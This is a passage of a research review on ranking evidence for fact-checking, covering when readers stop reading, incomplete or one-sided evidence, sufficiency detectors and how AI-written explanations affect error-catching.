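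A second experiment, with 36 people, is closer to evidence ranking. The tips came in random order in half of the races, while in the other half participants knew that the most reliable tip came first. Buying a second tip never paid off in the sorted races, yet people bought one 63% of the time, compared with 72% in the unsorted races. They won an average of €4,438 in play money in the sorted races, but would have won €5,430 if they had always stopped after the first tip. Hausmann and Läge suggest that people value feeling confident for its own sake.

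Readers may therefore keep reading even when told that the best sentence comes first. But reading on makes more sense with a ranked list than in the betting game, where a second tip could only agree or disagree with the first. A second sentence may contain evidence that the proof needs and the first sentence lacks.

Readers' thresholds may also change during a search. *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* (2018) models choice using a desired level of confidence that falls as deliberation goes on, because deliberating takes time. A reader who behaved this way would accept weaker evidence at sentence 12 than at sentence 2, so a poor ranking could lead to careless verdicts as well as extra reading.

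### Ranking against selection, with five readers

Alt and colleagues tested evidence ranking on five undergraduate computer science students from their own university, all fluent in English. They used 100 claims from their benchmark. Each student judged 40 different claims, 20 with ranked evidence and 20 with selected evidence, for a total of 100 verdicts on each version.

In the ranking version, GPT-4o had ordered the sentences incrementally. The student saw the claim and the top sentence, and could click to reveal the next one. At any point, they could choose "support", "refute" or "can't decide". In the selection version, the student saw all the sentences chosen by the adapted LAQuer selector at once and had to judge the claim from those alone.

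One claim shown in the ranking interface is that Margaret Thatcher was the most senior politician in the Conservative Party in 1975. According to the top sentence, the party's leader is its most senior politician, and the next sentence is about the election of a leader. A student who knows British history could judge the claim after reading only the first sentence, or neither, while another student would need both. The annotated minimum therefore applies only to readers with no knowledge of the subject.

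| | Ranking | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 94% | 74% |
| Wrong verdicts | 1% | 3% |
| Undecided | 5% | 23% |
| Average number of sentences read | 2.48 | 3.85 |
| Trials with over-reading | 10% | 35% |

The smallest sufficient sets of evidence averaged 1.88 sentences. With ranking, the students read about a third fewer sentences than with selection and reached more correct verdicts.

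### What the improvement consists of

Most of the 20-point gain in correct verdicts comes from students deciding more often. Students left 18 fewer cases undecided with ranking than with selection, but gave only two fewer wrong verdicts. When they decided, they were right in 94 of 95 cases with ranking (99%) and 74 of 77 with selection (96%), a difference too small to mean much with so few trials.

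Students with ranked evidence could keep asking for sentences until they had enough, while those with selected evidence couldn't. That difference alone could explain the gain, since the original version of this selector lost much of the evidence in its developers' own tests. Selection might have done as well as ranking if students had been given a button to show the remaining sentences. A fixed display of the top four sentences from GPT-4o's ranking, about as long as the selected sets, might also have done as well. The study included neither, so it doesn't separate the benefit of a good order from the benefit of access to all the sentences.

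With selection, "can't decide" may be the right answer, because the selected set may lack a necessary sentence. With ranking, it is always a failure to find or recognise sufficient evidence, since every claim in the benchmark has such evidence among its candidates. If most of the 23 undecided cases came from incomplete selected sets, the students were good at noticing that something was missing and rarely guessed.

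The difference in over-reading is weak evidence about when students stop reading. For the students with selected evidence, the selector decided how many sentences to show, and the study counted them all as read. The 35% figure therefore measures how often the selector included more than was necessary. A student may well have found the decisive sentence near the top and ignored the rest.

Only the 10% for ranking reflects the students' own decisions. It suggests that they seldom kept reading once they had enough evidence, unlike the people who kept buying tips in the betting game. The stopping model probably explains the difference. A complete proof immediately raises a reader's confidence above almost any stopping threshold, so reading another sentence adds little, while a tip that is right 75% of the time leaves plenty of doubt.

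### Why readers went 0.6 sentences over the minimum

On average, the students with ranked evidence read 0.60 sentences more than the minimum. Alt and colleagues suggest that people read slightly further than necessary to become more confident, but this is unlikely to be the main cause because the rate of over-reading was low. Over 100 trials, the surplus comes to about 60 sentences, so the ten trials with over-reading would have to contain about six unnecessary sentences each to account for all of it.

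Imperfect ranking is a simpler explanation. On the full benchmark, it makes the simulated reader read at least 0.8 extra sentences per claim. The students read fewer extra sentences than that, perhaps because the 100 claims in the test were somewhat easier, or because they sometimes stopped before they had seen all the annotated evidence. They may have given up, known the missing fact or found a partial proof convincing.

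The published results don't show how often students reached a verdict too early, which would be the most direct measure of whether readers know when to stop. The share of correct verdicts doesn't measure this, because an early guess is often right. The single wrong verdict would suggest about two early verdicts if students were guessing at random, but there could have been several more, because a student who relies on partial evidence or general knowledge will guess right more than half the time.

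### How far the result can be trusted

If the 100 verdicts in each version were independent, the 95% confidence intervals for the share of correct verdicts would be roughly 88 to 97% with ranking and 65 to 82% with selection. These intervals are too narrow because the verdicts come from only five students, and one careful or careless student affects 20 verdicts in each version.

The intervals are too narrow by an amount that depends on how similar each person's verdicts are. If the correlation within a person were 0.05, collecting 20 verdicts from each would multiply the variance by 1 + 19 × 0.05, or about 2. The 100 verdicts would then give as much information as about 51 independent ones, and the intervals would widen to roughly 84 to 98% and 61 to 84%. The comparison between versions is more reliable than these intervals suggest, because the same five students used both. A real difference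 therefore seems likely for these readers and this selector, but its size for other readers is very uncertain.

The students also weren't typical readers. They volunteered without pay and knew the aims of the research, so they may have read more attentively than someone checking a chatbot's answer between other tasks. Alt and colleagues call the study an initial exploration and recommend larger and more varied groups.

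No one in the study used a ranking by similarity, so the results don't show whether a method that needs much less computation would be good enough for people. The advantage of incremental ranking is also untested outside the simulation, because no one used a one-shot ranking from a language model. Alt and colleagues didn't record time or confidence, so we can't tell whether ranking saved time or whether the students who stopped first were also the least sure.

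### Accepting an answer without the evidence for it

Readers do much worse at noticing gaps when an AI system has already given them an answer. In *What Else Do I Need to Know?*, Goyal, Briakou and colleagues (2023) give the example of a system asked which non-Swedish actress starred in *The Light Between Oceans*. The system wrongly answers "Alicia Vikander" and shows a passage about the film that doesn't mention she is Swedish.

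In their experiment, 95 people recruited online each judged ten such answers, seven right and three wrong. Answering each question required two Wikipedia paragraphs. Some participants saw only the paragraph that contained the correct answer, while others also saw the second paragraph, which supplied the missing background.

| Evidence shown | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
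| One of the two paragraphs | 89% | 61% |
| Both paragraphs | 88% | 47% |
| Both, with the key sentences highlighted | not compared here | 46% |

The second paragraph reduced overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. But participants' confidence in their mistaken judgements rose from 3.55 to 3.89 on a five-point scale. That increase is less certain because it missed the strict significance threshold that Goyal and colleagues set to allow for multiple tests. Highlighting the key sentences made no difference to either problem.

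Sensible guessing, rather than a failure to notice missing evidence, could explain part of the 61%. Participants had to agree or disagree and couldn't answer "can't decide". Since seven answers in ten were right, someone with no way to check them would do best by accepting them all. In the stopping model, if a system is right about three times in four, the reader starts at odds of 3 to 1 that its answer is right, as if they had already read one good sentence. A reader content with 75% confidence would stop before reading anything.

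One participant described reasoning much like this. Some questions were about two games when the article covered only one, but the participant still chose "certain", explaining that "most of the time, AI made the right prediction". Teaching people to recognise sufficient evidence wouldn't help with that, because the participant had already noticed that the article was missing information.

Guessing can't explain the 47%, though. These participants had all the evidence they needed to reject the wrong answers and still accepted almost half of them. Readers can therefore have a sufficient set on the screen without putting it together. The students in Alt and colleagues' study did far better, with one wrong verdict in 100, but they read single sentences instead of paragraphs and saw no AI answer to agree with.

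In a further test, Goyal and colleagues sometimes replaced the useful second paragraph with one that was on topic but didn't help. Participants then accepted 60% of wrong answers, about as many as with one paragraph, and only 74% of right answers, compared with 93% when the second paragraph was useful. So they responded to what the text said, not simply to how much of it there was. This is somewhat reassuring for a ranked list in which many sentences are on topic but prove nothing.

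### When nothing seems to be missing

A gap is harder to notice if the text gives no hint of it. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) asked 1,261 people to advise a school whose water supply was drying up on whether to merge with another school or stay separate. A control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. The others read the neutral point and the arguments for only one side.

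People who had read about half of the information rated it just as adequate as the control group rated theirs, and felt just as competent to decide. They were also slightly more confident in their advice, averaging 71 out of 100 compared with 65. In the control group, 55% recommended merging. That share was 33 percentage points higher among people who had read only the arguments for merging, and 32 points lower among those who had read only the arguments against it.

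Greater confidence with less information can be rational. Starting from even odds, if each argument tripled the odds in favor of its side, three arguments for one side would make them 27 to 1, while three for each side would leave them even. By that reasoning, the half-informed group should have been far more confident than the control group, not just six points more. Their belief that they had adequate information is more telling, though Gehlbach and colleagues acknowledge that these participants had no way of knowing half the arguments were missing.

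Half of the people in the one-sided groups then read the remaining arguments. Gehlbach and colleagues had expected them to keep their first opinion, and about two thirds did. But enough people switched that the groups recommended merging about as often as the control group. The school was fictitious, so few participants would have held firm views beforehand. Fewer people might have changed their minds about a politically charged claim.

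This is encouraging for evidence ranking as long as readers look further, because the missing sentence can still change their minds. But they may not feel any need to see it. Readers with a "next sentence" button at least know that there is more, which the people with one-sided articles didn't, but they can't tell from the button whether the rest matters.

### Less evidence than people expect to use

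People also overestimate how much information they will use before they decide. In *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (Klein and O'Brien, 2018), one group looked at up to 40 paintings in a similar style, one by one, and reported when they knew whether they liked the style. Another group saw a collage of all the paintings and one full-size example, then predicted when they would know. The predictions averaged 16.3 paintings, but the first group needed only 3.5. The first group knew they would have to view all 40 anyway, so they weren't deciding early to finish sooner.

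The pattern held in other tasks. People expected to need more than five bad results in a row, such as low grades, before concluding that someone was a bad student or a bad athlete, but they reached that conclusion after about three and a half. Business students applying for a mock job tried to write exactly as many short essays as a hiring manager would read. They wrote an average of 3.8, but the managers decided after reading 2.1.

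Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) independently reran one experiment from each of 26 papers, including Klein and O'Brien's, in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*. They list 207 participants for Klein and O'Brien's original experiment, which matches the painting study, and 214 for the replication. FORRT's catalogue of replications records the result as successful in its entry *People use less information than they think to make up their minds*. Across all 26 experiments, only 14 replications succeeded and the new effects averaged 45% of the original size, so the general effect is more secure than the exact gap between 16.3 and 3.5.

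These experiments don't show that people stop too early, because whether someone likes a style of painting has no correct answer, and 3.5 paintings may be enough. People can also want too much evidence. In one of Klein and O'Brien's studies, participants guessed the winners of 20 US Senate elections from photographs of the candidates, and 60% gave up part of their winnings to look for longer than one second, although the extra time didn't make their guesses more accurate.

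The results suggest that asking readers how much evidence they want is a bad way to design a checking tool, because a fact-checker who plans to read ten sentences may decide after three. Klein and O'Brien expect people to look at more evidence when the stakes are high, as in a criminal case, but they didn't test this.

### Wanting a particular verdict

Whether people stop may also depend on whether they like the answer so far. *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* (2019) gives the example of patients, who are less likely to seek a second opinion after good news than after bad. The paper notes that this doesn't prove wishful thinking, because a dire diagnosis is often rare and so it makes sense to double-check it. The researchers therefore ran a laboratory experiment to separate what people wanted from what was likely, and concluded that motivation biases how people gather evidence.

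The bias can also favour bad news. In *Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions* (2021), participants watched televisions and telephones go by and judged which of the two a factory mainly produced. One kind of factory was desirable for them and the other undesirable. People under threat needed weaker evidence than a control group to decide that they were in the undesirable factory, but the groups did not differ for the desirable one. Anxious readers might therefore accept alarming claims too soon, and relaxed readers might do the same with pleasant claims.

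Even without a preference, people may stop because the evidence so far happens to agree. *Self‐truncated sampling produces more moderate covariation judgment and related decision* (2023) describes earlier findings that people forming an impression of someone may stop gathering information once that impression seems clear. According to *The tendency to stop collecting information is linked to illusions of causality* (2021), people who tend to stop early are also more prone to see a cause where there is none, for example to believe that a useless medicine works. One proposed explanation is that they give too much weight to cases that fit their initial idea.

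*Predecisional information search adaptively reduces three types of uncertainty* (2024) reports more favourable results. When exploring their options, participants looked first for kinds of outcome they hadn't yet seen, and when they stopped depended on how much uncertainty remained. A good reader of ranked evidence behaves similarly, looking for what is still missing instead of another sentence that repeats the first.

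Few readers would care where the band behind *Telos* formed, or about most other claims in the benchmark, but readers do care about political claims. Someone who hopes a claim is false could stop at the first sentence that seems to refute it, and a list that reveals one sentence at a time makes this easy. A fixed set would at least show readers any contrary sentence it contains before they decide. Testing ranked evidence on claims that readers want to believe or reject would show whether the five students' low rate of early mistakes extends to such claims.

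## What if the evidence is incomplete or one-sided?

In Alt and colleagues' benchmark, a reader can always safely stop at the first sufficient set of sentences, because further sentences can't invalidate a proof. Evidence about real claims is rarely so conclusive. The list may omit a sentence the reader needs, or a later sentence may overturn what the earlier ones seemed to prove.

*The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025), a report on a competition for fact-checking software, includes a claim from November 2020 that the USA had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. According to the first two pieces of evidence, emissions were 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 and 6,472 million in 2017. According to the third, carbon dioxide emissions rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. The annotators' verdict was "conflicting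 evidence/cherry-picking". One could dispute that verdict, since a rise of 3.4% would still leave emissions about 9% below the 2007 level, but a reader who stops after the first two pieces will accept the claim without having weighed the third.

### Deleting part of the evidence

To study missing evidence, researchers need cases where they know exactly what is missing. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) created such cases by deleting parts of the complete evidence for claims from FEVER, HoVer and VitaminC, a collection based on Wikipedia edits. They removed either a whole sentence or an optional part of one, such as an adverb, a number, part of a date or a subordinate clause. The remaining text still reads fluently, so the grammar doesn't show that anything is missing.

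They trained three small language models to check claims and kept only the claims that all three judged correctly with the full evidence. They then ran the models on the shortened evidence and picked 3,000 cases, a third from each row of the table below. Human annotators decided whether the remaining evidence was enough. The collection is called SufficientFacts.

| Models' conclusion | Annotators: still enough | Annotators: not enough |
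|---|---|---|
| All three: still enough | 570 | 430 |
| All three: not enough | 28 | 972 |
| Models disagreed | 177 | 823 |

The three models were nearly always right when they all found the evidence insufficient, but wrong 43% of the time when they all found it sufficient. The sample has equal numbers of cases from each row, so these rates don't represent ordinary use.

The models overlooked deleted sentences more often than deleted phrases. Among the cases that all three models considered sufficient, annotators disagreed in 69% of those with a missing sentence and 26% of those with a missing phrase. This is partly because deleting a whole sentence more often removes necessary information. The difference matters for ranking because a reader who stops early misses whole sentences.

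Among the phrases, the models were worst at noticing missing adverbs (21% accuracy) and best at noticing missing dates (63%). For example, one claim is that Richard Rutowski heavily revised the screenplay of *Natural Born Killers*. Without the word "heavily", the evidence still shows that he revised the screenplay, which is easy to mistake for proof of the claim. When a claim gives a date, the lack of one in the evidence is probably more obvious.

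The annotators agreed closely with one another, but unlike ordinary readers, they must have known what had been deleted, because they had to say whether the missing part was irrelevant or repeated elsewhere. SufficientFacts therefore provides a standard for judging models, but it doesn't test whether people notice gaps on their own.

Models can learn to detect insufficient evidence more often. Atanasova and colleagues added automatically shortened evidence to the training data, which improved this detection by up to 17.8 F1 points and ordinary fact-checking by up to 2.6 points.

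### A signal that the evidence may not suffice

A program could check the list before anyone reads it. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) developed such a check for questions in *Sufficient Context*. They call a text sufficient if it contains everything needed for a definitive answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas, but it becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one solved example, matched the judgements of human annotators in 93% of 115 test cases.

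Joren and colleagues then used this rater to study how models behave when their sources are inadequate. Giving models sources made them abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84% of questions without sources and 52% with them, and for Gemini 1.5 Pro the figure fell from 100% to 19%. Some of that drop is desirable, since the sources often contained the answer. But when they didn't, the models frequently gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

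Blocking every answer based on insufficient text would discard many correct ones, because the stronger models still answered 35 to 62% of such questions correctly, by guessing or from what they had learned in training. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to decide when it should answer. Among the questions the model answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2 to 10%.

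They tested the signal on models, not readers. It could appear above a ranked list to warn readers that the sources may not settle the claim, which might save them a fruitless search. How useful the warning is depends on how many lists lack sufficient evidence. Suppose that 13% do, as in the Wikipedia search by Pavlíček and colleagues, and that the rater misjudges 7% of both sufficient and insufficient lists. Out of 1,000 lists, it would flag 121 of the 130 insufficient ones and 61 of the 870 sufficient ones. About a third of the warnings would be false, and readers who saw several false warnings might start to ignore them all.

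The signal also can't detect one-sided evidence. Joren and colleagues deliberately count a text as sufficient even if the answer it contains is wrong, because a system in use has no answer key. The rater would detect a contradiction between two passages in the list, but it would probably rate the first two emissions figures as sufficient, since neither shows the rise in 2018.

### Easy examples teach the wrong lesson

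A detector trained on examples of insufficient evidence may learn to detect something else. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, trained the same model several times on scientific claims from SciFact, changing only the examples labelled "not enough information". The easiest version replaced the evidence in these examples with a fixed marker, while others used unrelated text or text that was on topic but did not settle the claim. The researchers tested the models on 54 hard cases in which two annotators had confirmed that the evidence was on topic but insufficient.

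| Training examples of insufficient evidence | Hard cases recognised |
|---|---|
| Fixed marker in place of evidence | 0% |
| Unrelated text | 22% |
| Text from a cited paper that isn't evidence for the claim | 68% |
| Text that shares many words with the claim | 69% |
| Balanced mix of easy and hard examples | 92% |

The model trained on the marker got a perfect score on test cases with the same marker because it had learned to recognise an empty field. On the hard cases, it usually labelled the claim as supported. With only 54 cases, the difference between 68% and 69% is not meaningful, but the gap between the easy and hard cases is far too large to be chance.

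General language models can have this problem too. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, recognised 96% of the hard cases without special training, partly because it chose "not enough information" too often. After training on the marker alone, it recognised 1%. People also need to check the hard examples. Of 250 that Qiu and colleagues' rules had produced, 10.8% either settled the claim after all or were unclear.

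The sentences in a ranked list are nearly always on topic, so a warning for readers has to work on the hard cases. Before relying on such a warning, a newsroom would need to know what kind of examples its developers tested it on, because a high average score could come entirely from easy examples with empty fields or irrelevant text.

Pavlíček and colleagues found a similar weakness when they moved from small collections of evidence to full ones. For 39 of their 65 Wikipedia claims labelled "not enough information", the small collection contained nothing on the subject. When the same system searched all of Wikipedia or large archives of web pages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. On the Wikipedia claims, the loss came from those labelled "not enough information". A likely explanation is that a full encyclopaedia nearly always has something on the subject, which the model wrongly treats as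 proof. More elaborate search procedures didn't restore the lost accuracy.

One claim that the system wrongly labelled "not enough information" is that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The system found a sentence saying that the holiday honours them, and the model concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was false, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. A validation rule found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information". Someone who searched further because of this label would be looking for evidence they already had. A tool should therefore distinguish between finding no evidence, finding only related evidence, and failing to reach a valid verdict.

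### The AVeriTeC results

Pavlíček and colleagues also point out that no system in the second AVeriTeC task scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence. The winning system scored 0.10 on claims with insufficient evidence and 0.06 on those with conflicting evidence, and the averages were 0.03 and 0.02.

These scores make such claims look harder to recognise than they are. A correct verdict earned credit only if the system had also retrieved adequate evidence, so the average score was just 0.22 even for supported claims and 0.28 for refuted ones. Only 4.2% of the 1,000 test claims had insufficient evidence and 1.7% had conflicting evidence, and some teams stopped using those labels. The rules also required open models that could run on a single graphics card and average no more than a minute per claim, so current large models might do much better.

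A smaller comparison, which avoids the retrieval condition, asked people to read evidence that the systems had retrieved and give their own verdicts. Where they chose "not enough evidence", the systems had declared the claim refuted in 41% of cases and supported in 30%. Where they saw conflicting evidence, the systems had still chosen one side in 88% of cases. The comparison covered only 198 pieces of system output, so the exact shares are uncertain, but as in SufficientFacts, models tend to rule on claims that people would leave open.

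### Citations that don't prove the verdict

*The Warrant Gap* (Dey and Collomosse, 2026) measured how often models reach a verdict that their cited evidence doesn't prove. For every "supported" verdict a model gave, an NLI model checked whether the cited text implied the claim. With direct prompting, the text implied the claim in only 30 to 69% of these verdicts, depending on the model and the dataset. On FEVER, Gemma2-9B gave the right verdict for 88.7% of claims, but the cited text implied the claim in only 49.7% of its "supported" verdicts.

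The figures may understate the quality of some of those citations. The prompt asked for only one passage, which puts claims that need two at a disadvantage. However, when the checker accepted a citation, it was almost always right, with a precision of 0.98 against human annotations. The three models were also small, with four to nine billion parameters.

Dey and Collomosse sort the failures by cause. The cited text may be about the wrong person or event, or about the right one but with a different date, number or action. Another failure, which they call patchwork aggregation, occurs when each passage supports one part of the claim but the passages describe different things. A ranked list of single sentences makes this mistake easy. The two decisive sentences about *Telos* refute the claim only if both refer to the same band called Forevermore. If one came from a page about another band of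 that name, a reader who saw only the sentences could not tell. Showing the source and page title beside each sentence would usually prevent this with little extra reading.

The last cause is harder to fix. A quoted sentence may support the claim on its own, but not when read with a condition or exception in the surrounding text. An automatic check of only the quoted words will miss this, and Dey and Collomosse say that their method doesn't solve the problem.

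Letting readers open the surrounding text works when the qualification is nearby, as when the next sentence begins with "however". It wouldn't help with the emissions claim if the figure for 2018 came from a different article. Readers also have to suspect a problem before they click, and the readers given only one side in Gehlbach and colleagues' experiment saw no reason to. Showing the neighbouring sentences automatically removes the need for suspicion but roughly triples the reading. A compromise would be to show them only when they contain a contrast, a condition or a later date. Alt and colleagues didn't test any of these displays on their students.

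### When no counter-evidence exists

Most benchmarks assume that a false claim has a sentence somewhere that contradicts it. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) gives the example of a false claim that half a million sharks could die to make COVID-19 vaccines. A sentence contradicting this is unlikely to exist, because nobody publishes reports that vaccine production will not kill sharks. Fact-checkers refuted the claim by finding that it rested on the false assumption that these vaccines contain squalene, a substance harvested from sharks.

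To see how common this is, Glockner and colleagues took 100 false or mostly false claims from the fact-checking organisations PolitiFact and Snopes. They set aside 25 that depended on images, scam pages or fake messages, and examined how fact-checkers had refuted the rest.

| Main way of refuting the claim | Claims |
|---|---|
| Showing that the claimant's reasons don't support it | 35 |
| Finding evidence that contradicts the claim itself | 20 |
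| Tracing it to an unreliable source, such as satire | 14 |
| Finding no trusted evidence in its favour | 5 |
| Relying on expert statements | 1 |

The ranking methods of Alt and colleagues suit the 20 claims in the second row. For the 49 claims in the first and third rows, the fact-checker had to know where the claim came from. One such claim said a protest in Holland was against COVID-19 measures. An article about a protest against gas extraction refutes it only if both concern the same protest, which the claim's wording can't establish. A ranker would need the original post, image or link, as well as the claim, to have a basis for putting the article first.

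Ranking sentences by how directly they address a claim can favour false evidence, because pages that repeat a false claim match it closely. Glockner and colleagues examined search results for 100 false claims in MultiFC, a large collection of published fact-checks, after excluding claims for which a program had detected a fact-checker's conclusion among the results. They found supporting results for 40 claims, and for 35 of these the supporting pages were misinformation. Only 15 of the 100 claims had refuting evidence that didn't come from an existing fact-check. Ranking would often put a repetition of the false claim first, so a system that searches the open web needs to assess sources before it ranks sentences.

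Benchmarks can hide this problem. In MultiFC as a whole, the program found traces of the fact-checkers' own conclusions in the search results for 69.7% of 16,244 false claims. A model trained on this material got 59% of verdicts right for PolitiFact claims with such traces and 26% for those without. A published fact-check is useful to someone checking an old rumour, but a new claim doesn't have one yet.

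### When absence counts as evidence

Fact-checkers refuted five of the claims because no trusted evidence supported them. This kind of refutation depends on what a search failed to find, which a ranked list can't contain. How strongly the lack of evidence counts against a claim depends on how likely the search was to find evidence if the claim were true. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and a search would find a credible report 90% of the time if it were true and never if it were false. Finding nothing then lowers the probability that the claim is true to 9%. If the search would find a report only 30% of the time when the claim is true, the probability is still 41%.

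Models can mistake a lack of support for a claim for evidence against it. In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge 406 claims in molecular biology. With five retrieved abstracts per claim, its verdicts matched those of expert databases only 52% of the time. It refuted too many claims because it counted a failure to find support as evidence against them.

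Ai and colleagues' own system, ProClaim, searches in rounds. It records the facts it finds and whether each supports or opposes the claim, and a separate judge scores whether the record is sufficient. The system stops when the score reaches 0.8 or after four rounds. Ai and colleagues note that stopping too soon can leave the evidence one-sided, while searching longer can bring in noise and conflicting evidence. ProClaim's verdicts matched the databases for about 79% of the same claims.

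The tool could tell a human reader which sources it searched, for what period, and with which queries. The reader could then distinguish "no report found in five abstracts" from "no report found in the main news archives" and judge how much the lack of a report matters.

### Why the top sentence has so much power

When readers stop early, the sentences they see first have a large advantage. The students in Alt and colleagues' study read 2.48 sentences on average. If readers with that average were equally likely to stop after every sentence, only 36% would reach the third sentence and 13% the fifth. Real readers are more likely to stop after a sentence that looks conclusive, even if it is misleading.

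Searching for support also makes weak evidence look strong. Suppose a random sentence about a true claim seems to support it 30% of the time, and a random sentence about a false claim does so 10% of the time. If a reader starts undecided and a randomly picked sentence supports the claim, the reader can be 75% sure the claim is true. Now suppose a program goes through 34 sentences and shows the most supportive one. If the claim is true, the program is almost certain to find a supporting sentence. But even if the claim is false, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9³⁴, or 97%. A supporting sentence found this way justifies only about 51% confidence, although the reader sees the same words. The calculation assumes that the sentences are independent, but the problem arises whenever a program has many chances to find support and doesn't report how it searched.

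In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) tested this kind of selection on people. They used multiple-choice questions from English exams in China, each about a short passage. For every answer, right or wrong, a program picked the sentence from the passage most likely to lead a model to that answer. People answered the question after seeing only that sentence.

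People chose any given wrong answer 15.8% of the time when they saw no sentence from the passage, and 31.1% of the time when they saw one that the best program had picked to support that answer. Every sentence was a genuine quotation from the passage, so checking the quotations would not have exposed the problem. Right answers were still easier to support. A sentence in their favour raised the share of people choosing them from 52.5% to 74.6%. The sentences picked by the programs were about as persuasive as those picked by human annotators. Today's language models are far more capable than the ones in this test and might find more persuasive sentences, though a short passage contains a limited number of them.

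### Showing both sides

Perez and colleagues also tested a remedy in which competing programs each picked a sentence to support their own answer, and people saw all the chosen sentences together. With the best methods, people answered 73.2% of the questions correctly after reading 3.3 sentences on average, compared with 82.3% after reading the full passage of about 18 sentences.

Competition between answers may not explain all of the improvement. When sentences were picked only for their similarity to the question, readers were correct 69.7% of the time, compared with 65.7% to 73.2% for the methods that picked sentences for each competing answer. With only 100 questions, the best method's lead over similarity could be due to chance. It is clearer that people do much better with sentences for every answer than the one-sided test would suggest. The next section covers how AI-written arguments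 for both verdicts affected readers' accuracy in later experiments.

A ranked list could apply the same idea by alternating between sentences for and against the claim, starting with the strongest on each side. In the emissions example, the rise in 2018 would then come first or second. Fact-checkers would have to read more when all the good evidence is on one side. A proof that needs one sentence would end at position 1 or 2, and a proof that needs three would end at position 5 or 6 instead of 3. A system could limit the extra reading by alternating only when it finds a credible sentence on each side.

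Alternation can also create a false balance. For many of the claims Glockner and colleagues studied, the supporting sentence would come from a page of misinformation, and there would be no direct counter-evidence. It would be more accurate to leave the opposing side empty and say what the program searched, because a weak sentence there would make the false claim look stronger.

The first sentence may still have an advantage. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) gives models a controversial question with one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", and counts how often the answer agrees with each. It runs every pair in both orders, because earlier research found that order biases models' answers. An experiment that gives human readers for-and-against lists would also need to test both orders, and to let readers stop after the first sentence.

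## Does reading less make verdicts less accurate?

Students in Alt and colleagues' test read less with ranked evidence than with selected evidence and were right more often (94% against 74%), but nobody timed them. Other researchers have timed people who checked claims or AI answers with different amounts of text. Some gave them extracts (passages copied unchanged from the source). Others gave them a summary generated by a language model, or an explanation, which is a model-written argument for a verdict. All of these shorten the reading, but an explanation also gives readers a conclusion.

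### A full article, three passages or an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people recruited online answers that an AI system had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Each article came with five answers, such as where the study took place and what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers produced the wrong ones by prompting a model for plausible but incorrect answers, such as "Alberta, Canada" as the location of a Scottish study.

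Participants marked each answer as correct or incorrect. One group of 54 had the full article as a searchable PDF. Another had only the three paragraphs that BM25, the word-matching formula, ranked closest to the answer. The last group had only an explanation by GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI.

| | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
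| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted as correct | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Confidence in own judgement, out of 5 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the AI's answers, out of 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The group with explanations accepted far more than 70% of the answers, though only 70% were right. This suggests that the explanation makes checking less reliable, even though it seems to save almost half the time and the differences in accuracy are not statistically significant.

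### How many errors each group caught

Accuracy and acceptance together determine how many wrong answers got through. Let w be the share of answers that are wrong, a the share that readers accept, and A the share that they judge correctly. The accepted answers are the right ones that readers accept plus the wrong ones that they accept. The correct judgements are the right answers that readers accept plus the wrong ones that they reject. Subtracting one from the other and rearranging gives

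wrong answers accepted = (w + a − A) / 2.

For the explanation group, the share of all answers that were wrong but accepted is (0.30 + 0.865 − 0.808) / 2, or about 0.18. Out of every 100 answers, 30 were wrong, and these readers accepted about 18 of them.

| Per 100 answers | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught, out of 30 | 22 | 24 | 12 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 8 | 6 | 18 |
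| Right answers rejected, out of 70 | 6 | 11 | 1 |
| Share of errors caught | 74% | 81% | 40% |

If the true share of wrong answers were 28% or 32%, the bottom row would change by only about two points. Irons and colleagues plot these shares without printing the values, but the tests they report fit the calculation. The explanation group caught significantly fewer errors than either other group, and the gap was larger against the passages group.

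Most of this doesn't show up in overall accuracy because the explanation group hardly ever rejected a right answer. It doesn't show up in their confidence either, since they were as confident as the other groups. They also trusted the AI's answers more, although the answers were equally good in all three groups.

For someone whose aim is to find errors, the explanation saved no time over the full article if wrong judgements took as long as correct ones. On that assumption, readers spent about 207 seconds per error caught with the full article, 136 with the passages and 209 with the explanation. The published times cover only correct judgements, which in the explanation group were mostly acceptances. If people accept an answer faster than they reject one, some of that group's speed comes from how rarely they rejected anything.

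The prompt used to generate the explanations probably made the result worse. It instructed the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", whether or not the answer was right. The model sometimes objected to a wrong answer anyway, and Irons and colleagues kept those objections. But they told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, so participants often mistook a one-sided defense of the answer for an impartial check. A model instructed to look for mistakes might help them catch many more.

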